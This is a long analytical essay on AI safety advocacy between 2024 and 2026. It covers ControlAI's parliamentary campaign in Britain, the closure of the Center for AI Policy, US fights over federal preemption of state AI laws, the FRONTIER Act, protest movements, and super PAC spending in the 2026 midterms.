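The statement signed by 125 British legislators says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician who wants a law like SB 53 could sign it without supporting a ban. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the national parliament and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The September 2026 letter that explicitly asked for a ban had more than 70 signatories from the national parliament, so ControlAI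 has kept a fairly large share of its support while asking for much more.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledged the conflict of interest. Their own figures support a more modest conclusion. ControlAI's 93 national signatories were split almost equally between elected MPs and unelected peers, so it recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a small campaign for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a single year.

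ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour. Parliament had already adopted a climate target when Zero Hour began, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. Reaching the same pace from that starting point is an achievement, but it is a poor guide to whether the signatures will lead to a law.

### From endorsements to law

ControlAI has drafted proposals and found politicians to introduce them. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the amendment as joint work. In September the government rejected calls for such a "kill switch", according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

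That same month, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that ControlAI had drafted it. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because the government controls most of the debating time. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was therefore unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for November 13.

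A serious weakness in ControlAI's strategy is that it mostly briefs ordinary members of parliament, while companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. The support of one minister may help the bill more than dozens more signatures from MPs outside the government.

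The government has moved towards one request in the September letter, which asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. On November 30, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that controlling AI would be the main goal of that presidency (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes human control, openness about risks and independent checks, with no ban. Burnham also cited warnings from the government's AI Security Institute and had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ControlAI may have made MPs more receptive, but these events don't show whether it changed Burnham's mind.

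In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Both were still in committee when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* described them. The bills would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. ControlAI had shown congressional offices in both parties a narrower draft that would let other AI development continue. The bills are therefore evidence that politicians will now support a ban, but not that Congress adopted ControlAI's version.

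One campaign in lgonza's comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, changed British law substantially. It began in 2005 and helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008. Like ControlAI, it had a specific demand, but Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than a hundred organisations joined the campaign's coalition. This is only one case, but it suggests that ControlAI may eventually need a much larger network to turn its endorsements into a law.

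### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong laws to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its most ambitious proposal was a licensing system, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced models. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, but it ran out of money and closed in 2025.

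CAIP had some success in drafting bills and gaining access to Congress, but its licensing proposal did not become law. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. It also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of their sponsors cited it in press releases. A former staff member conceded that nobody really knew how much difference CAIP had made.

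The same staff member blamed the closure on both CAIP's own mistakes and a funding system that favoured research. CAIP had hired too quickly, so some employees did not suit their jobs and the team lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. By a very rough estimate, direct advocacy received $20 million of the $800 million that funders spent on AI safety each year. At least three people researched AI governance for every person doing advocacy.

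Some funders doubted the strategy itself. They worried that an advocacy group could use up the little time that congressional staff had for AI, or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Others reportedly trusted AI companies to behave responsibly and thought it was too early to lobby for strict rules. CAIP's defenders replied that its meetings created interest in the subject that other groups could use. For example, Representative Bill Foster spoke at a CAIP event and later attended other AI safety groups' events. CAIP also tried to avoid partisanship by working with both parties.

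The shortage of money for advocacy made CAIP vulnerable, but it doesn't explain why CAIP closed when other groups survived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave money to CAIP, also supported Encode, and Encode had a larger grant from the Future of Life Institute. Several people who knew the funders told the former staff member that CAIP's own shortcomings were the main problem. The staff member at first blamed the funders but later gave more weight to those shortcomings, which makes this part of the account more credible. But CAIP's demand was unusually ambitious, so funders may have judged its mistakes more harshly than they would have judged the same mistakes in a group with more modest proposals.

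A year after CAIP closed, Sanders and Casar proposed a federal department to oversee advanced AI, which shares much with CAIP's licensing plan. If Goldstone was right that groups win mainly when circumstances change, CAIP's worst failure was closing too soon to use the opportunity.

### Attempts to make the groups work together

CAIP's closure also raises the question of whether American advocates could have divided the work better. One online post discussed "orphaned policies", useful proposals that no organisation was promoting. In response, a member of the French AI safety centre CeSIA complained that every group was pushing its own idea. The member thought more people agreed on the risks than on the solutions, and suggested uniting around "red lines", precise limits on unacceptable risks.

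An advocate who had tried to coordinate the American groups replied that talking had helped somewhat. The advocate said the groups shared information about their work but did not pick one task and drop their other plans, because they had different funders, principles and interests. This is one person's experience, and the advocate gave no details of the attempts. It fits Weible and Nohrstedt's distinction between weak and strong coordination, since groups can exchange information for years without agreeing on a joint plan.

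The Californian sponsors had differences too, but they had a senator with a bill, a legislative deadline and a text that gave each of them something they wanted. Economic Security wanted a public computing cluster, which stayed in both SB 1047 and SB 53. This gave the group its own reason to keep working for the safety rules through a veto and a second year of negotiations.

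## What have broad alliances on AI gained and given up?

The groups that fought federal preemption of state AI laws only had to oppose the same proposal, whereas the Californian sponsors needed a text with something in it for everybody. Shared opposition was enough in 2025, when Congress considered overriding state laws twice and dropped the idea both times. It became harder to maintain in June 2026, when the override came in the same bill as federal safety rules that some of the groups wanted.

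### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives was working on a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of all state and local AI laws for ten years. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against this moratorium, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). The signatories included a stage actors' union, an association of school superintendents, the climate group 350.org and a union of workers at Google's parent company.

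In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a version that would have taken funding from states that enforced their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered an amendment to remove it, as Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. The Senate adopted her amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

No single body seems to have directed the opposition. Demand Progress collected signatures from mostly left-leaning groups, which presumably had little influence over the Republicans who controlled the Senate. Anton Leicht, a policy writer at the Carnegie Endowment, gave most of the credit to people on the right. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argued that Blackburn and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had convinced senators that ordinary voters opposed the moratorium. He thought PauseAI had contributed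 very little by comparison.

The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium makes the alliance look stronger than it was. When a measure loses by that much, its supporters have usually given up before the vote, so the margin is a poor guide to how many senators the campaign persuaded. The moratorium was also easy to oppose, because it would have removed state laws without replacing them with federal ones.

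Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations to oppose the attempt, according to its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies for AI safety laws, kept a public list of politicians and commentators who had spoken out against it. ARI's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reported that 103 of the 280 state lawmakers who signed another opposition letter were Republicans. State lawmakers of either party have their own reason to object because preemption takes away their power to legislate on AI. Congress left the provision out of the defence bill in December.

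| Attempt | What it would do | Who opposed it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Block all state AI laws for ten years | More than 140 organisations; Blackburn and Bannon | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Ban state AI laws | More than 250 organisations; 280 state lawmakers | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Sue states and withhold broadband money | Governors and lawmakers of both parties | Signed; no court ruling on its lawsuits |
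| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years | More than 130 organisations; 203 state lawmakers; ARI | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override state rules on catastrophic risk | ARI, in part; other safety groups praised it | One sponsor is rewriting it again |

The alliance had less success with the president than with Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, attacked the order, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Their opposition could not stop it because an executive order doesn't need votes in Congress.

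A campaign can win every vote in Congress and still lose some of the laws it set out to protect, because states can drop or weaken them afterwards. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Other pressures may have contributed in both states.

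### What the Great American AI Act offered

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. He found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and on June 4, 2026 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act to invite comments before anyone formally introduced a bill.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents, and hire outside auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also give the office $100 million a year for three years and the power to write detailed rules.

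These were substantial gains for people worried about catastrophic risks, since neither California's law nor New York's requires outside audits. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that federal rules could also work better than state ones. California's law, for example, lets a company comply by publishing a very thin safety plan, as he thought xAI had done. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for such plans. Illinois requires audits, but the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expected auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal office that licensed auditors could prevent that.

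In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws, such as those against fraud, would stay in force.

### The dispute over "development"

The organisations that signed Demand Progress' letter of June 18 accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile and wanted Congress to pass them separately. They also thought the distinction between developing and using AI would not work in practice, because a company usually makes a model refuse dangerous requests by training it to. If a state bans chatbots from explaining how to build a biological weapon, the company has to change how it develops its chatbots. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about development.

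The signers worried even about lawsuits the states would win, because a state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to enforce a law against a very rich company prepared to fight for years. The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress two days earlier gave a similar warning.

Some of the letter's examples were stronger than others. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office itself named a Californian law on publishing summaries of training data as one the draft would override. The letter also cited an Arkansas law that requires self-driving cars to be able to cross railway lines safely. That law decides when a car may operate on the road, so Arkansas would have had a good case that it regulates use.

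Bullock, who researches AI law and liked the draft's safety rules, agreed that the override was too broad. It applied to laws "specifically regulating" development, a phrase that no existing preemption law uses, so it was unclear how courts would read it. He concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written. His view matters here because he did not have to satisfy unions or parents' groups.

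Companies and campaigners also disagreed about whether differing state laws were a problem. An industry association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The signers of the June letter said that very few state laws regulated companies and that legislators had deliberately kept those few consistent. Both statements can be true, because the association's count includes every kind of AI law. The signers were mostly right about laws on the largest developers' safety plans, since New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's.

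### ARI's advertisements

ARI opposed the draft on the day it appeared. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to the news syndicator ArcaMax. The group then ran advertisements against Trahan.

Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that these advertisements did not mention the safety rules and focused on preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht said he liked the draft, which may have influenced his description. But if his account is accurate, the advertisements exaggerated, because the draft expressly left states free to regulate how people use AI.

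The message makes sense for a broad alliance. Voters who have never heard of outside audits of frontier models can still be angry about harm to children, and so can unions and conservative parents, so ARI's allies could have endorsed the advertisements in full. The disadvantage is that a safety group spent its money without explaining AI safety, and attacked one of the few members of Congress who had written a serious bill about it.

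### Can a broad alliance make a deal?

Leicht thought the advertisements were a symptom of a larger problem. Safety groups had joined a broad alliance to defeat the 2025 moratorium, and he argued that such an alliance is good at stopping bills but can't easily change direction. Most of its members care about children, jobs or the power of large companies. They would not give up state laws on those subjects in return for audits of frontier models, so the safety groups could not accept that trade without breaking with their allies.

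Leicht did not think the draft would have passed anyway, and was more concerned about what politicians would learn from its reception. A member of Congress who cares about catastrophic risks but disagrees with unions or privacy groups might conclude that proposing a compromise leads to hostile advertisements. Some possible co-sponsors may already have stayed away for that reason, although Leicht had no way to count them.

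Safety groups had a reasonable case for refusing the deal. More states were passing laws, and voters were paying more attention to AI, so Congress would probably have to offer better terms later. Safety groups also needed their allies, the unions and parents' groups that had helped to defeat the moratorium, which would have wiped out the safety groups' own state laws too. If the safety groups had then traded away the laws those allies cared about, they could hardly have asked them for help again. Leicht acknowledged the related argument that Democrats will write most technology regulation and cannot build a majority against labour and child-safety groups.

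Delay does more harm the faster AI advances. Bullock thought that AI could have very serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the government would need years to build the expertise to regulate it. If he is right, a law passed two years later has to be considerably better to justify the delay.

### The deal improved

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version of its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that states could no longer impose their own rules on developers for openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws protecting minors and rules on the use of AI. The Commerce Department would also gain the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

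Bullock had predicted that most of the AI safety community would support an override limited to the subjects the federal law covered. Many safety specialists did respond well to the bill. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode, whose own Californian law the bill would override, said it was a step in the right direction but still needed changes. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill, according to *ICYMI*, from the same office.

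ARI was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledged that the sponsors had dealt with some of the critics' concerns, but warned that the override might still reach further than they intended, for example to laws protecting patients and consumers. The override would now last indefinitely, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. It would also take effect at once, although ARI expected the new market for auditors to take years to develop. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, raised the same concern about timing.

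These events count against the strongest version of Leicht's objection, since the June alliance did not prevent a better offer, but they support a weaker version. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the July bill, and none of them had signed the letter from 130 groups. Public Knowledge had not signed it either. So the groups that moved towards a deal were ones that had not signed the letter, although signing it would not have prevented a group from negotiating.

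The narrower bill also shows that the allies' interests conflict less than Leicht suggested. The June draft would have given safety groups federal audits partly at the expense of other groups' laws, whereas the state laws at stake in the July bill were mainly the safety groups' own, on frontier models. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, said in December that states should keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia still opposed broad preemption. A legislator with those views could plausibly accept the narrower bargain.

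It isn't clear how much the opposition contributed to the improvement. The sponsors had published the draft to get comments, and Trahan's office had been willing to fix some of its flaws before July. Public Knowledge negotiated with her staff while ARI attacked her in public, and either approach could have worked without the other. AI was also in the news for other reasons. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model, which made it obvious that there was no proper federal procedure.

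### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a third version, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

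The outline is close to what the June signers had asked for, a federal minimum that states can exceed. Groups that expected a better offer were right, in large part because of an election result they could not have counted on in June. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development until 2029.

But the new version may be harder to pass. Companies wanted preemption so that they would have only one set of rules to follow, which a federal minimum doesn't give them. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump, who asked Congress in March to override state laws he considered too burdensome, would also have to sign the bill. By early December 2026 Congress had neither overridden the state laws on frontier AI, some of which had yet to take effect, nor passed a federal law to replace them.

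### Protests and local groups

Protest groups face a harder task than opponents of a bill, because they need people to agree on what to demand. PauseAI, which began in 2023, has national organisations in countries such as the United States and Britain and an active local group in London. It accepts anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

Its demonstrations have usually been small. In February 2026 it organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new British group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The march had about 300 people at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* called the march the largest AI protest in Britain so far. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had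 drawn only a few dozen people.

The marchers went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Speakers talked about extinction, autonomous weapons and corporate power. Many marchers were more concerned about data centres' water use or AI companies copying artists' work. PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, told them they had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down.

That is vaguer than what either group usually demands. PauseAI wants a halt, and Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. An assembly might vote for a pause, but it might also be content with payments to artists and limits on data centres. The two groups could march together because nobody had to choose between these outcomes.

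### The Future of Life Institute's left-right alliance

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a broad alliance by inviting about 90 political, religious and community leaders from the left and right to a private meeting at a hotel in New Orleans. They found out who else was coming only when they arrived. This account comes from The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (not Phinney's book of the same name), an AI-written summary of a report by The Verge. The summary dates the meeting to January 2025, but its chronology is confused, so the date may be wrong.

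The institute now runs a campaign called "Protect What's Human", with $8 million of advertising about families, work and national identity. According to the summary, more than 700 public figures signed a related call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. The signatories include Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

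This alliance has a wide range of members, but one organiser chooses the guests and pays for the advertising. That makes it easier to keep to a single message than in a march open to anyone. But the alliance began with a secret meeting, which is awkward for a campaign that objects to a few powerful people making decisions about AI for everyone. A list of famous names also doesn't show how many voters would support a ban if it meant giving something up.

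### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Social Change Lab, the research group that summarised the survey of protest scholars, thinks a mass movement could be useful. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, it lists five things movements need: grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, money and other resources, and a political opportunity. People had many complaints about AI at the time, but Hollywood writers, Google employees and victims of faulty facial recognition were fighting separately.

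Cathy Rogers, who worked on the group's research, pointed to the climate movement as a model. Some climate groups block roads and others buy shares in oil companies to influence them, but they agree on the goal of limiting global warming. She suggested in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that groups worried about AI could meet regularly to look for a shared goal of their own. "Slow down" is one candidate. So far, though, more organisations have united around keeping existing state laws than around any other goal.

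Leicht opposed building such a movement, mainly because he expected other causes to take it over. He thought the useful demands on AI safety would keep changing with the technology. A demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have been out of date within a few years. A large movement finds it hard to change its demands, because supporters see that as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can use the number of deaths to justify moving from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction fell last year. Leicht therefore expected the movement to drift towards more popular complaints about technology companies.

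ARI's advertisements suggest that this fear has some basis, since even a professional safety group found it easier to campaign on other people's concerns. In a 2025 poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

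Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First drew the opposite conclusion from the public's priorities. He argued that if few people put extinction first, safety groups will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with people who care about jobs, surveillance or children. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, the safety movement's most ambitious demand, gives McCoy's view some support. Sanders built his career on opposing the power of billionaires. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, in February 2026 and introduced the bill seven months later. The meeting may not have caused the bill, but in this case populist politics clearly did not push the subject of extinction aside.

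Leicht also worried that movement-building would make genuine public support look fake. He thought senators had believed the opposition to the 2025 moratorium was genuine because no organised campaign on the populist right had preceded it. This is plausible for Bannon's followers, but Demand Progress had openly organised its letter, and the Senate still removed the moratorium. Paid advertising such as the Future of Life Institute's is a better test of his argument, because opponents can easily point to who is paying.

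PauseAI's American branch also fears that AI will divide the parties as climate change has. Some evidence is reassuring. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas congressman, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had opposed, later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He may have won for reasons unrelated to AI, but his position evidently did not stop Republican voters from backing him. The alliance's balance could still change now that Democrats control Congress and will write the bills.

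Violence is the most serious way a few members could damage everyone else. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over about two years. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law and immediately condemned the attack, but any group that wants to grow has to let in people it knows little about. The Center for AI Safety could deal more easily with a new employee who had said on a podcast that people should burn down AI laboratories, and it parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him.

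Leicht accepted that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public can tell them apart, but he doubted that the public could do so in AI safety, where the same funders might support both. Rogers gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members became unpopular by blocking major roads but drew attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. The attack on Altman's home does not seem to have shut moderate groups out of Congress. Three months later, Trahan's office was publicising Encode's praise for her bill.

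## Should AI safety advocacy speak through one organisation or many?

Leicht's doubt that the public can tell AI safety groups apart rests on his account of their origins. The first groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and an overlapping community of self-described rationalists. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), Leicht wrote that these groups depended on very few funders, mainly Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and, for a time, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They recruited from a few English-speaking universities, with help from organisations such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The same funders decided which organisations to start, and founders copied what had already worked.

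In his view, this produced organisations that agree about much more than the dangers of AI. They comment on the same issues, favour the same policies and seldom contradict one another in public, so politicians treat them as a single group and blame all of them for one member's mistake. One of his examples was SB 1047, which some groups took the risk of fighting for. He thought most of the others suffered when it failed.

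The first half of this diagnosis has held up well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) still described AI safety nonprofits as a small world and noted that two of the alarmed experts it quoted, Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board and Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR, are married to each other. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, also helped found Public First, the largest election fund on the same side.

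There is less evidence for the claim about shared damage. A year after vetoing SB 1047, the governor signed SB 53, which two of the earlier bill's three sponsors had also backed, and other lobbying groups carried on after CAIP closed. The damage could still be real, since nobody records the meetings that legislators decline. But these cases suggest that one group's failure hurts the others less than Leicht feared, at least when the failure is a lost bill or a lack of money rather than a scandal.

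### Leicht's two remedies

Leicht wanted safety groups to differ openly in their politics, with some clearly Republican, some allied with unions, and others concerned only with a narrow subject such as AI agents. A party invites its own people to help plan its platform and gives them government jobs, but it rarely does either for an outsider who agrees with it on one issue. Governments also prefer advisers who seem to be on their country's side. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, had portrayed GovAI, a British research centre, as a foreign agent.

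Groups that differ can also take bigger risks. A group that had allied itself with Donald Trump's movement in 2023 would have had allies in the White House two years later, but the alliance would have been a burden if Trump had lost the 2024 election. Suppose that four groups each make such a gamble, with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them ends up with good access to the government is 30% if they all make the same gamble and 76% if their gambles are independent.

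This reasoning works only if one well-connected group is enough. One is probably enough to get a hearing after an AI accident. But passing a law may require several groups to press different legislators for the same text at the same time, and groups that take pride in their differences will find it hard to agree on that text.

He also wanted to separate four kinds of work that many safety groups combine, because he thought each gets in the way of the others: reporting what experts agree on, researching policies, lobbying for them, and campaigning in public. Opponents can dismiss a scientist who works closely with lobbyists as a campaigner. Researchers who hope for government posts have to avoid the partisan arguments that lobbyists sometimes need. Public campaigners may do best when they are free to be outrageous, but a legislator who has had paint thrown at her by a protester will not ask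 the protester's colleagues for advice.

Leicht accepted that American think tanks often combine research with advocacy successfully. He thought this works when few people have heard of a subject, when political parties agree on a goal but lack technical solutions, or when a think tank serves one political camp, as the Cato Institute does on the right. In 2025 he did not think AI safety groups were in any of these positions.

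Campaigns for AI laws offer mixed evidence for this second proposal. The sponsors of SB 1047 divided the work between them, but ControlAI combines most of these roles and has still signed up British MPs quickly. Separation also makes it harder for lobbyists to answer technical questions, and a lack of technical expertise was one of CAIP's weaknesses. The proposal is most convincing for expert advice. A lobbyist loses very little by doing some research on the side, but people who summarise what scientists agree on become much less useful once politicians suspect them of wanting a particular bill.

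### The case for one large organisation

The model for a single, powerful organisation is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. As Sledge explained in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), it built an enormous fund, punished candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and rewarded friends in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed the credit. Other members of Congress could conclude that opposing the industry put their own seats at risk, without Fairshake having to spend anything against them.

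Only an organisation with a lot of money can make this kind of threat. Suppose it costs $8 million to attack a candidate seriously. A fund with $96 million can do so in 12 races, and any of the 435 members of the House could be a target. If the same money is split equally among eight groups with different priorities, each has $12 million and can afford only one attack, and a member who offends one group may well have pleased another.

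A large fund can also protect politicians who speak up about AI. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, began donating to candidates because he feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence about AI, as Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). A legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill will want to know that somebody can pay to defend her, and a dozen small groups can't easily promise that.

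A single organisation can also choose one demand and keep to it, and a legislator who makes a concession knows who has accepted it. The networks that Gerlach studied lacked this discipline. Some supporters of consolidation also want to commit fully to the alliance with unions and child-safety groups, because they expect Democrats to write most technology law.

Even Leicht conceded in 2026 that size and age help an organisation. People in Washington distrust newcomers who arrive with a lot of money, trusted senior staff are scarce, and testing messages takes time. When Anthropic looked for a political group to fund, it had only a few established ones to choose from.

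He replied that extra money does little good beyond a certain point. A fund first has to find a message that some politicians can use, and give them enough support to stick to it. After that, its money mostly goes to winning elections, where opponents can spend too. He also thought that no single fund could represent the likely donors. Many employees of AI companies will become very rich when their companies go public, and they disagree about almost everything except the importance of AI. Some want to nationalise the companies, and others want them to keep releasing their models so that the public can see the risks.

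### Who paid for the 2026 elections

The 2026 US elections tested some of these claims, because each side had one large network and the safety side also had several smaller groups.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation under a single federal law. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

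Public First has a similar structure but wants stricter rules. Its co-founders are Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) explained in April that a nonprofit called Public First Action is tied to three super PACs and does not have to name its donors. By then Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million. Its gifts for the year later reached $40 million, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million in total, so Anthropic supplied half. Sledge reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. This may make little difference, because the nonprofit can spend other donors' money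 on elections and Anthropic's on the rest of its work.

Two newer groups concentrated on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance tries to make the AI industry's money a liability for anyone who accepts it. Its donors include AI company employees, a teachers' union and an association of professors, and it had raised $11.7 million by October. Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and by Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, opposed six Republicans.

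Some employees bypassed all of these groups and gave directly to campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 this way by the end of March, or over $12,500 per donor. Candidates can spend such gifts on whatever they need most, whereas a super PAC has to guess what that is.

According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races by November 6, $44.4 million of it on the safety side and $27.9 million on the industry side. This figure predates the reports that committees had to file by December 3, and other totals are higher. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the total at $79 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First said it had spent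 more than $63 million and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Those figures may include state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, and costs that federal filings do not count as direct spending on candidates.

By July, safety groups had raised far less than the industry, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). They still ended up spending more because they used their money, while Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

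### New York's 12th district

Roughly a third of the money went into a single race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was one of the candidates. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other groups also helped Bores, and Fortune (2026) put the total for both sides at $27 million.

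Shortly before the vote, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that the advertisements seemed mainly to have made Bores better known. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either of the rival companies.

The two sums seem to have cancelled out, since Lasher was the favourite and won. But Bores might have finished much further behind without his supporters' money, or won if Leading the Future hadn't spent against him.

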